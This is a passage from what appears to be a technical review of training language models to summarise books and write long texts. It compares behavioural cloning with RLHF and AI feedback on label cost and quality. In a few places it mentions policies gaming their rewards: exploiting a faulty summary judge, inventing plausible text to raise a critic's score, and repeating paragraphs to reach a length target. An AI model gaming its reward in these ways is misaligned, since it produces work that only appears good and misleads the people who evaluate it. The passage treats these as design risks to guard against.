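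The tree is still used to prompt models that have no special training for it. *BooookScore* (2023) compared it with updating one running summary after each part of the book. The tree gave more coherent summaries, but the running summary could keep more detail. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses both methods for books that exceed a model's context. *NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) first rewrites dialogue as description and then summarises in stages, without any fine-tuning. It reports gains of up to 30% over earlier systems on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to a reference summary.

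A model that can take in a whole book may still not use all of it, and may rely on memory instead. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarise 25 classics, once from the full text and once from only the title and author. The same two models then judged which summaries were more complete. Summaries from the full text usually won, but for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* the summaries from memory often did better. The judges did not check each claim against the book, so an invented event could have counted in a summary's favour. Even so, the result shows why it was important that Wu and colleagues chose unseen books, since a good summary of a classic is weak evidence that the model used the text it was given.

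*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' summaries of 150 novels with the plot summaries on Wikipedia. The novels averaged 147,000 tokens. Another model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described, and was fairly accurate on four novels that people had matched by hand. The Wikipedia summaries skipped 22% of chapters. GPT 5.4 skipped 17%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%, and the other models between 29% and 45%. The models' figures include summaries written from the title alone. When given the full text, the models skipped 27% on average.

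Most models also gave more space to endings than the Wikipedia writers did, especially when given the full text. Wu and colleagues' labellers had instead complained of too much attention to the beginning. Hicke and colleagues found the emphasis on endings across 150 very different books, so it looks more like a general tendency of the models than a response to each story. Wikipedia's choices are not the only good ones, though, and a summary may have good reasons to dwell on an ending.

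In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had annotators rank summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models against human references. They ranked the human summary above each model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On a five-point scale, they rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, but rated GPT's and Claude's summaries 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones for coherence.

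Coherence was one of the main weaknesses of the 2021 summaries, so the models' relative strengths seem to have changed. However, Liu and colleagues pooled five datasets, and only one of them consists of very long texts. Their results also conflict with earlier studies in which people preferred models' summaries to the references. To explain this, Liu and colleagues suggest that people making a single overall judgement overlook missing content when a summary is fluent, but this can't be the whole explanation, because their own annotators' overall rankings also favoured the human summaries. Differences in the quality of the references may matter as much. Newer models have replaced the ones in these evaluations, so the gap may already be smaller.

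### Judging summaries of whole novels

A reward model for whole-book summaries would have to detect when a summary contradicts the book. *LongNovel* (2026) tests this by giving models long stretches of a novel and a summary that may contain errors, such as a wrong name, a reversed cause or an invented event. Half the summaries are accurate, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
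|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.5% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 76.0% |

Most models did worse on longer texts, though DeepSeek-v4-flash did not. The test has only 100 summaries at the greatest length, so DeepSeek's 83% there could plausibly be between 75% and 90%. The small Qwen model improved greatly after supervised fine-tuning, even at 100,000 tokens, although its training texts were only about a third as long. Its skill at judging summaries therefore carried over to longer books, much as skill at writing them did in the book project. Even so, a judge that is wrong about one summary in five would make many errors that a policy could exploit during RL.

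### New ways to train on long texts

Recent training methods for long texts do not need a judge of whole-book summaries. In *Think Before you Write*, Papoudakis, Lapata and Keller (2026) trained models to describe characters from books averaging about 98,000 words in one collection and 129,000 in another. They call RL underexplored for hard-to-specify tasks like this one.

Their solution divides the work between two models. The first reads the text in chunks and writes short questions and answers about the character, such as who the character's sister is. RL rewards it for answers that are supported by a human-written description and that cover its contents. The reward therefore applies to separate facts, which are easier to check than finished prose. The second model writes the description from the text and these notes, and can learn to do this by BC on the human descriptions. The notes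 made descriptions more faithful and more informative, whereas the model's own built-in reasoning made them worse. Papoudakis and colleagues did not compare BC and RL on the same task, so their results do not show which works better.

Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, deal with the problem that Wu and colleagues left open, how to reward an early summary for its effect on later ones. Their policy goes through a text piece by piece and keeps one running summary z of limited length. A separate model, the critic, estimates how likely the right answers Y to a set of questions about the text are, first without the summary and then with it. At each step the policy earns

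log q(Y | z) − log q(Y),

where q is the critic's probability. If the summary raises the probability of the right answers from 0.1 to 0.5, the policy earns log 5, or about 1.6. If one of the questions were about the muddy glove, leaving it out would cost reward at that step, without waiting for the end of the book. Rewards at later steps also count towards earlier updates.

With this reward alone, a policy might learn to invent plausible text that happens to lead to the right answers. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a second reward for summaries that stay close to the previous summary and the text just read. They gradually reduce the weight of these step-by-step rewards during training so that success on the final task counts for more.

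On scientific papers and long dialogues, the method did better than supervised fine-tuning and other forms of RL, and it needed no human comparisons. No one has tried it on novels. The choice of questions would determine which parts of a novel's story the summary keeps, so people would still have to say what matters in the book.

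## Comparing the methods at equal labels and equal hours

The best-known result favouring RLHF over BC compared policies trained on different data. In the Reddit experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, an RLHF policy did better than a BC policy ten times its size. But the RLHF policy had also learned from paid labellers' comparisons, while the BC policy had only Reddit users' summaries to imitate. RLHF may have done better because it is the better method or because the BC policy had worse data.

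### What the Reddit policies learned from

Reddit users summarised their own posts in a line or two, and nobody checked the summaries. The paid labellers first worked through a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before judging a pair, they wrote down their interpretation of each summary without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities. The researchers kept good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest. On one set of summaries, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

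Labellers also rated the summaries for accuracy, coherence and coverage. The RLHF policies beat the BC policies on all three, especially coverage. In one published example, a young man asks for advice about his first ever date. The BC summary says he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, but leaves out that it is his first date. The RLHF summary includes that detail, his nerves and the plan to cycle there. A BC policy may learn to omit such details because the people who wrote its training summaries were writing for readers who had the full post.

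The RLHF policy could also train on more posts. RL needs no reference summary, so Stiennon and colleagues drew on a pool of 287,790 posts for it, more than twice as many as had a summary suitable for BC. This difference is fair, because being able to practise on unlabelled inputs is a real advantage of RLHF. The difference in the quality of the human work is unfair to BC, and removing it would require the same people to write the demonstrations and make the comparisons.

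### Equal numbers of labels from the same people

Wu and colleagues ran this experiment in their work on summarising novels in stages. To save labelling time, they used only single passages from the openings of books. The same trained labellers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, and every policy had 6 billion parameters.

The researchers trained BC policies on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then sampled pairs of summaries from each of the two smaller BC policies and collected about as many comparisons as that policy had demonstrations. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons and ran one round of RL. They sampled the BC policies at the best temperature for models of this size, so poor sampling did not put the baseline at a disadvantage.

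RL on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as BC on 10,000 demonstrations. With 20,000 labels in total, RL on an even mixture of demonstrations and comparisons clearly beat BC on demonstrations alone. Careless Reddit summaries therefore can't fully explain RLHF's advantage.

The result also depends on how much data there is already. BC improved less with each additional demonstration, and Wu and colleagues concluded that RL becomes more efficient once the policy has passed a certain level of quality. This makes sense because once a policy imitates its demonstrators fairly well, another demonstration mostly repeats what it has learned, but a comparison of its own outputs can still reveal a fault. If the policy is poor, both summaries in a pair may be bad, and a preference between them teaches it little about writing a good one.

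### What the labels cost in hours

Demonstrations and comparisons take labellers different amounts of time. Wu and colleagues estimated that a labeller needed 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. A demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes, and a comparison would have taken 4 minutes if the labeller had read the passage only for that comparison.

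In practice, labellers usually saw three summaries of the same passage and compared every pair. Sharing the reading time among three comparisons brings the estimate down to

2.5 / 3 + 1.5 ≈ 2.3 minutes each.

The measured time was even lower, at 1.8 minutes. The researchers suggest that labellers saved time because the same summaries appeared in more than one pair. The table uses 6.5 minutes for a demonstration and 1.8 for a comparison.

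| Total labels | BC, all demonstrations | RL, half demonstrations and half comparisons | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,080 hours | 690 hours | About equal |
| 20,000 | 2,170 hours | 1,380 hours | RL |

At the larger size, RL produced the better policy with 36% less labelling time. The second 10,000 demonstrations took 1,080 hours, enough time to collect about 36,000 comparisons. The researchers did not train a policy on that many comparisons, so the size of RL's advantage at equal hours is unknown.

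Comparisons are quick to make, but each one contains very little information. Three summaries can be ranked in six ways, so a full ranking carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, or 0.86 bits for each of the three comparisons. Disagreement between people lowers this further. If a label is right 77% of the time, a choice between two equally likely options carries about 0.22 bits. Wu and colleagues estimate that a demonstration could contain thousands of bits. By this count, all 10,000 comparisons together contained no more information than a handful of demonstrations.

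The amount of information in a label is a misleading measure of its value. A demonstration contains more information than a comparison, but most of it concerns which of many acceptable wordings the writer happened to choose, whereas all the information in a comparison is about which summary someone thought was better.

Having labellers read a passage once and write several demonstrations from it did not work. The researchers briefly asked for summaries of the same passage at different lengths, but these were too similar to be worth collecting. At higher levels of the tree, a demonstration took 10 to 15 minutes, about as long as a set of three comparisons, so each comparison again took roughly a third as long as a demonstration.

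Sharing one reading among several comparisons matters more as documents get longer. If comparing two summaries of a whole book took ten minutes, a labeller who made only one comparison after 12 hours of reading would have spent 12 hours and 10 minutes, hardly less than the 13 hours for a demonstration. With three comparisons per reader, the average time for each would fall to 4 hours and 10 minutes.

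Wu and colleagues tested only one model size, one round of RL and passages of about 600 tokens. They mixed demonstrations and comparisons only in equal parts, so the best ratio could be quite different. They also did not train a policy offline on the same comparisons, so the experiment supports RLHF as a whole but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the comparisons and how much from on-policy training.

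The table also leaves out computing costs, which can be substantial for RL. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 320 GPU-days Stiennon and colleagues used for their larger policy would cost about $15,000, or 24 cents per comparison in their dataset.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI used the same approach to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows written instructions. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked model outputs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Most prompts came from users of OpenAI's models. Nearly half were for open-ended writing, and only 4% were for summaries.

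The researchers had demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000, and another 31,000 unlabelled prompts for RL. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter RLHF policy to those of a BC policy of the same size 73.4% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the policy had not simply learned the tastes of the labellers who produced that data.

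The BC baseline was strong. Ouyang and colleagues trained it for 16 passes over the demonstrations, although its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first. The extra passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the outputs, which is further evidence that the BC loss is a poor guide to quality. They also used the reward model to choose the final BC policy, so even the baseline benefited from the rankings.

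The RLHF policy still had more data, because it had everything the BC policy had plus the rankings. For each ranked prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Because the pairs overlap heavily, a ranking of nine outputs contains at most 18.5 bits, or about half a bit per pair. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they processed the pairs from each prompt together.

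Nobody trained a BC policy on demonstrations for all 46,000 labelled prompts. The 73.4% figure therefore measures the benefit of adding rankings to a fixed set of demonstrations. It does not show what the contractors could have achieved by spending the same time on more demonstrations.

The source of demonstrations also matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, using about a million examples from each. These models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons, respectively, against the BC policy trained on the contractors' 13,000 prompts. The public tasks were mostly ones that a program can score, such as classification, while the users mostly wanted open-ended writing. A weak BC result can therefore reflect badly chosen demonstrations, even when there are many of them.

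### Demonstrations from a stronger model

If better demonstrations improve BC, a good enough demonstrator might make the RL stage unnecessary. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, using language models in place of people. A teacher model wrote the demonstrations, and a critic model chose between pairs of outputs. Training on a critic's choices is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

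At the time, developers often took demonstrations from GPT-3.5 and judgements from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues reproduced this setup with several open models. They first trained each model by BC on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then applied DPO to GPT-4's judgements on the rest. This usually gave much better results than BC on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points.

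But BC on GPT-4's own answers did as well or better for every model tested. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, adding its judgements brought little or no improvement over BC alone. The pattern was the same with Claude. The test should have favoured the policies trained on judgements, because the critic was also the final judge and had the same instructions in both roles. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from pairing a weak teacher with a strong critic.

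To explain this, the researchers simulated a choice among 100 possible outputs. The teacher's outputs ranked around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around the 40th. Training the student by BC on 500,000 of the teacher's outputs gave a higher average reward than optimising it on 500,000 judged pairs of its own outputs. The student almost never produced anything as good as the teacher's typical output, so its pairs contained hardly any good outputs to reinforce.

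The formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows how large this problem can be. Suppose a student writes an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and this answer scores one point more than all the others. With β = 0.1, optimisation multiplies its probability relative to the others by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the student would still write it only about 2% of the time. A single demonstration from the teacher would show the student the answer directly.

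The quality of the student's samples was only one obstacle. Sharma and colleagues took two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama and Mistral, and trained each on the other's judged pairs instead of its own. Llama's win rate rose only from 45.0% to 47.6%, and Mistral's fell only from 71.1% to 68.5%. The choice of base model mattered far more than which model had written the pairs.

All these policies were trained with DPO on a fixed set of judged pairs. In Swamy and colleagues' controlled experiments, on-policy training with a reward model beat offline DPO by about 6 percentage points, so a full RLHF pipeline might have kept some advantage over BC.

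Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to human labels. People who write answers in bulk may lack the time, knowledge or motivation to write detailed ones, yet still prefer detailed answers. The same person can therefore write weak demonstrations but judge answers well, which would explain why RL still helped in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, where the same labellers did both. A language model, by contrast, may be better at answering a question than at judging between two answers.

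The objection also requires a teacher that is better than the student, and developers of the strongest models may not have one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports training 8-billion-parameter models on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred output and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The 8-billion-parameter models improved even though the models that wrote the outputs were both weaker.

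In one example, Tülu, an 8-billion-parameter model, improved at school mathematics after learning to prefer a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to those of a 1-billion-parameter one. BC on the weak answers made it worse. BC pulls the policy towards the level of the answers it imitates, whereas preference training uses the difference between two answers. If that difference points towards better answers, the policy can improve beyond the level of both. Comparisons can therefore be useful when good demonstrations are unavailable. Here the labels came from the sizes of the two models, so no person or critic had to judge each pair.

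### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Developers can divide a budget between demonstrations and preference labels. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) tested different mixtures in more than 1,000 training runs, with budgets of up to 20,000 examples and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It used BC followed by an offline preference method, usually DPO, on summarisation, general helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics.

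Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best mix tended to include a larger share of comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with one-quarter demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters demonstrations. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that comparisons become more valuable once BC has brought the policy to a reasonable level.

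Skipping demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base models often gave a one-word answer, and preference training alone did not teach them to show their reasoning in the required format. Using less than 10% of the budget for demonstrations fixed most of this problem and raised mathematics scores by 15 to 20%.

The summarisation results have the same weakness as the original Reddit experiment. Raghavendra and colleagues took their demonstrations from Reddit users and their comparisons from the dataset by Stiennon and colleagues, whose workers were more careful than the Reddit users. The results for instruction following and mathematics are better evidence, because models generated both the demonstrations and the comparisons.

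Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, found that many ways of splitting the annotation budget between demonstrations and preferences work nearly as well as the best one. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters with both DPO and an on-policy method. For most tasks, the splits that scored within 10% of the best one covered 55% to 75% of the range between all demonstrations and none. Splits that worked well for a small model usually worked for a larger one too, so a developer can use a small model to search for a good split.

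A tolerance of 10% is generous, though, and could hide differences that users would notice. The range tended to widen for larger models, but Wang and colleagues point out that this may be partly because 10% of a higher score is a larger allowance. They also scored summaries with ROUGE, so their summarisation results may make the choice of mixture look less important than it is.

The relative price of human demonstrations and comparisons is also less certain than the timings from the book project suggest. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. At those prices, a demonstration could cost between about 25% less and 50% more than a comparison, whereas in the book project a demonstration took 3.6 times as long as a comparison. The estimates come from different projects and tasks, so a developer would need to time both kinds of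 label on their own task.

### When models supply the labels

AI labels are so much cheaper than human labels that collecting comparisons instead of demonstrations saves very little money. Raghavendra and colleagues paid GPT-4o prices of $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration and $0.0011 for each comparison. At these prices, 20,000 demonstrations cost $46, and 10,000 of each cost $34. The choice then depends much more on which kind of label produces the better policy.

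AI judgements may not be cheaper than demonstrations. Sharma and colleagues argue that they may cost more, because the critic has to read the prompt and two complete answers. At GPT-4o's prices, however, judgements appear cheaper, at least for short mathematics problems. One likely reason is that providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and a verdict can be very short.

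*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI preference data at equal cost. It estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30. For the AI data, an 8-billion-parameter model generated the prompts and candidate answers, and a 32-billion-parameter model voted 32 times on each pair. Each finished pair cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarisation. For summarisation, $1,000 therefore bought either 769 human comparisons or more than 50,000 AI comparisons.

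They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, first by BC on the preferred outputs and then by DPO on the pairs. The AI data did at least as well as the human data at every budget tested for both, from $100 to $1,000. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or declined. On helpfulness, the best human data did better than the AI data for two of the three models, but only at $13,000.

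On Reddit summaries, human data never matched AI data. At $13,000, Llama trained on human data won 59% of comparisons with the reference summaries, while the best result with AI data was 72%. Mixing the two sources gave win rates between 52% and 56%. Small amounts of human data made another model, Qwen, worse. Its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 examples, and did not recover until it had trained on about 6,000.

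These results do not show that models judge summaries better than people do, because the summaries in the two datasets came from different writers. Reddit users and much older models wrote the summaries in the human comparisons, which Stiennon and colleagues had collected by 2020, while a newer model wrote those in the AI data. Banerjee and colleagues began with BC on the preferred summaries, so the policies trained on human data were imitating weaker writers. Sharma and colleagues identified the same problem in AI feedback.

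The final judge was also a language model, and it may have favoured the style of other models' writing. The researchers checked its choices against those of two team members on 50 pairs of summaries. It agreed with one of them 78% of the time and with the other 66%, while the two people agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Fifty pairs are too few to rule out such a bias. Testing whether human or AI judgements are more useful would require collecting both on the same pairs of summaries.

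## Long answers and long-form writing

In the book project, a labeller could compare two summaries of a passage in less than a third of the time it took to write one. Comparisons save less time when the judge has to check an answer against its sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing the web. Their contractors spent about 15 minutes on each demonstration and 10 minutes on each comparison.

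### A model that looks up its answers

Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model receives a text description of its browser's state, including the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions. It replies with one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling down or quoting an extract. When it stops browsing, it receives the question and the extracts it has quoted, and writes an answer of about a paragraph, citing the extracts.

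Demonstrators did the same job in a more convenient version of the browser, and BC trained the model to issue the commands they had issued. Without this stage, GPT-3 could not have used the browser because it did not know the format of the commands, so RL would have had no successful attempts to reinforce.

The contractors produced about 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons, which took roughly 1,550 and 3,600 hours respectively, based on average times. To compare two answers, a contractor read both and their references. Contractors did no research of their own, so they judged whether the references supported an answer, which is easier than judging whether it was true. Pairs of contractors agreed about 73% of the time, a rate similar to that of the labellers of Reddit summaries.

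Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They used it to train the BC policy further with PPO and a KL penalty, and also to select the best of up to 64 answers from the BC policy (best-of-n). The table shows labellers' preferences for the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Answers compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Best-of-64 against BC | 68% |
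| RL against BC | 58% |
| Best-of-64 against the demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 against the top-voted Reddit answer | 69% |

Drawing the samples from the RL policy instead of the BC policy brought little further benefit.

The researchers took the 56% as evidence that human feedback was essential, because they would not expect imitation alone to beat the demonstrators. The other figures support this reading. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the plain BC policy would have won about 37% of comparisons with the demonstrators, and the RL policy about 45%. On this estimate, only best-of-64 beat the demonstrators.

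The 69% result against Reddit answers is less informative. Many questions on the forum get only a few low-effort replies, and people often go there for an original explanation instead of one they could find on the web. For this test, the researchers removed the citations from the model's answers, hired new judges and gave them only brief instructions.

### Why best-of-64 did better than RL

Both methods relied on the same reward model, so the difference must come from how they used it. Nakano and colleagues suggest four reasons. The simplest is that best-of-64 uses 64 times as much computation on every answer. It also suits an unpredictable environment like the web, where it is hard to tell in advance which pages will be useful. Best-of-64 can follow many routes and choose between the results afterwards, which a policy that browses only once cannot do.

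Best-of-n may also have been less prone than RL to over-optimising the reward model, because most of the reward model's training data came from BC and best-of-n policies. Finally, RL has many settings to tune, while best-of-n has almost none.

The distance each method moved from the BC policy fits the third explanation. The researchers stopped RL at a KL divergence of about 12 per browsing episode, whereas best-of-64 can reach at most 3.2. The RL policy had therefore changed much more but gained less. The second explanation would matter less for summarising, where the model already has the whole text. Stiennon and colleagues had found best-of-n and PPO about equally good at that task.

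RL and best-of-n may have combined poorly because both exploit the same reward model, including its errors. RL also makes a policy's outputs less varied, so 64 samples from an RL policy offer less to choose from.

The researchers used human ratings and the reward model's scores to choose the BC policy's sampling temperature and the number of passes through the demonstrations. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between BC and RL, and it meant that the BC baseline also benefited from the preference comparisons. As with InstructGPT, the best BC policy was not the one with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations, so using the lowest-loss policy as the baseline would have overstated RL's advantage.

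**What more demonstrations might have achieved.** Each doubling of the demonstrations raised the BC policy's score by about 0.13 points, according to a separate reward model. RL's 58% preference over BC corresponds to a lead of 0.32 points on the same scale. If the trend continued, matching RL would take 5.6 times as many demonstrations, or about 7,000 more hours of work, which is twice the time the contractors spent on all the comparisons. Matching best-of-64 would take more than 50 times as many demonstrations. These are long extrapolations from an automatic score, but they suggest that the comparisons were a good use of time even at 10 minutes each.

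### Learning to write thousands of words

WebGPT's answers are about a paragraph long. Researchers have since trained models to write essays, reports and stories of thousands of words. LongWriter (2024) learned mainly by supervised fine-tuning on long texts that other language models had produced. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) object that the quality of these texts limits what the new model can learn, and that likelihood training gives no direct signal about whether a long text is coherent as a whole.

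Their own model starts from Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, and learns to write by RL. The reward has three parts:

- A reward model trained on human preferences between pieces of writing scores overall quality.
- A length score gives full marks within a target range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay, and proportionally fewer below it. An essay of 1,350 words would get half marks.
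- A format score penalises repetition, because a policy could otherwise reach the target length by writing almost the same paragraph again and again.

The researchers put the three parts on a common scale before averaging them, so that none dominates. They used no KL penalty.

Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, tracked progress by comparing the policy's responses to 100 writing requests with those of six other models. These comparisons produced Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing. RL raised the policy's rating from 200 to more than 600 when the policy responded immediately, and to about 1,200 when it planned first.

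Another version reached a rating of about 1,400. Before RL, the researchers had trained it to predict the next token in 30 billion tokens of mostly books, reports and academic papers, and it was already rated above 1,000 when RL began. About 1% of the extra text was reasoning by the earlier RL-trained policy, which may explain some of the higher starting rating. Even so, the best result came from a model that had first learned to predict a large amount of good writing, which is close to imitation even though nobody wrote the texts as demonstrations.

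Wu, Bai and colleagues report that RL significantly outperformed supervised fine-tuning on long-form writing. However, the judge in their Elo tests was the same model they had adapted into the writing reward model, so the two may favour the same qualities and miss the same flaws.

*From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports another set of scores on WritingBench, a benchmark of 1,000 writing requests on which a model grades the responses. LongWriter-Zero scored 80.3 out of 100, and two versions of LongWriter scored 58.0 and 62.9. But LongWriter-Zero has 32 billion parameters, while the LongWriter models have 8 and 9 billion, and they started from different base models, so the gap could have several causes besides RL.

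### A fairer test on story chapters

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, compared BC and RL on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and had people judge the results. The model had to write the next chapter of a novel, given an outline of the whole story, a summary of the chapters so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of what should happen next.

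For its behavioural cloning baseline, one study fine-tuned the model on 1,004 published chapters from 22 books. For RL, it trained a policy to write a detailed plan, which an unchanged copy of the original model then turned into a chapter. The reward measured how much the plan helped that copy predict the real next chapter, so the training signal came from the published text rather than from anyone's preferences.

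The judges, who worked in creative writing, preferred the RL system's chapters to the BC model's 90.0% of the time and to the original model's 76.5% of the time. They preferred the BC model's chapters to the original model's only 15.0% of the time, so BC had made the model considerably worse. The BC model's chapters were repetitive, even after the researchers automatically cut off obvious loops. Only 23.7% of the words in a typical BC chapter were distinct, compared with 32.7% for the original model.

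Each comparison uses only 20 judgements, so the margin of error is around 20 percentage points. The two largest gaps are well above that. The RL model's 64.7% win rate against an untrained model that also planned first could be due to chance.

The demonstrations were excellent. In early tests, judges almost always preferred the published chapter to a model's version. Gurung and Lapata suspect that the model overfitted and that a much larger dataset would have helped. The model also had to guess a lot, because the synopsis was on average only 7.4% as long as the chapter and left out most of the author's decisions. A model can lower its loss on such chapters by memorising them, but this does not help it write a chapter of a new book.

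RL also had an advantage that had little to do with the quality of its reward. It trained only the planner, while BC changed the model that wrote the prose, so RL had less opportunity to damage the writing. Using BC to train a planner on demonstrations would have made a closer comparison.

### Rewards for meeting a request's requirements

Writing requests often include requirements, such as a word limit, a format or a list of points to cover, that are easier to judge than literary quality. Ren and colleagues used these requirements to train a reward model without asking anyone to compare outputs. For each request, they treated a response to the full version as better than a response to a version with some requirements removed. They then trained several versions of Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on WritingBench and on the 100 requests from the *LongWriter-Zero* project. They report win rates for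 the *LongWriter-Zero* requests.

| Training | WritingBench score | Win rate on the 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 57.0 | 21.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.4 | 16.5% |
| RL with an existing reward model | 61.2 | 23.5% |
| RL with a language model as judge | 62.1 | 24.7% |
| RL with the requirement-based reward model | 64.4 | 26.1% |

Every form of RL improved results on both tests, while supervised fine-tuning improved one and worsened the other. The new reward model helped some other models less. Qwen3-8B, which was already much stronger, rose only from 74.9 to 76.2 on WritingBench. The reward barely measures originality or style beyond what the user asked for, so the results mainly show that RL is good at teaching a model to follow a detailed brief.

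**Writing a rubric for every request.** A rubric lists the qualities a response should have and describes what earns each score. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write a separate rubric for each request. The model proposes 15 to 20 criteria, merges them into 5 to 8 that overlap as little as possible, and then describes the levels of performance for each. For argument quality, for example, the levels might depend on whether the evidence is relevant and supports the conclusion.

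The rubrics have three uses. The same Qwen model writes five responses to each request, and the one that scores highest on the rubric becomes the demonstration for BC. During RL, the reward is the policy's total score on the rubric divided by the maximum possible score. The policy also sees the rubric before it starts writing, both in training and in use. For new requests, a small model trained on the earlier rubrics writes the rubric.

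Zhao and colleagues tested each stage with a 4-billion-parameter policy and also tried rubrics written in a single step. The WritingBench scores below are out of 100.

| Training | No rubrics | Single-step rubrics | Three-step rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 72.5 | 71.9 | 81.6 |
| BC, then RL | – | 76.6 | 86.3 |

The untrained policy scored 68.1. RL added 4.7 points with either kind of rubric, but the three-step rubrics had already added 9.1 points to BC. Most of the improvement therefore came before RL, from better-chosen demonstrations and from telling the policy what a good response should contain.

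After behavioural cloning alone, the small policy scored 81.6, while the 32-billion-parameter model that had written its demonstrations scored 78.8. But the small policy had imitated the best of five attempts, and it had a rubric during the test, which the larger model did not.

Four human experts also scored responses without knowing which model had written them. They gave the original 4-billion-parameter model 0.546 out of 1 and the fully trained one 0.708. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.741, ahead of LongWriter-Zero at 0.684. These ratings confirm that the whole procedure improved the writing, but only a model judge compared the separate stages. The improvement was also uneven, as the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the summarisation part of another benchmark, HelloBench, fell from 0.736 to 0.685.

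RL's advantage can disappear if demonstrations are cheap enough to collect in much larger numbers. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 base models on general open-ended requests, using GPT-4o-mini to write the demonstrations, and averaged the results over five benchmarks.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
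| BC on 10,000 demonstrations | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| RL on 10,000 prompts, rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| RL on 10,000 prompts, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| BC on 100,000 demonstrations | 30.5 | 38.5 |

RL did better than BC at both sizes when the number of prompts was the same, but BC overtook both forms of RL when it had ten times as many demonstrations. Training on rewards derived from the reference answers did slightly better still, at 31.1 and 39.8. It would rarely be practical for people to write ten times as many long texts, but a model can, and for some kinds of writing the texts already exist.

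### Fine-tuning on authors' complete works

The strongest case for imitation in long-form writing comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading US graduate writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. Each writer received 20 excerpts by the author they were imitating, along with a description of the style and a detailed description of the passage's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

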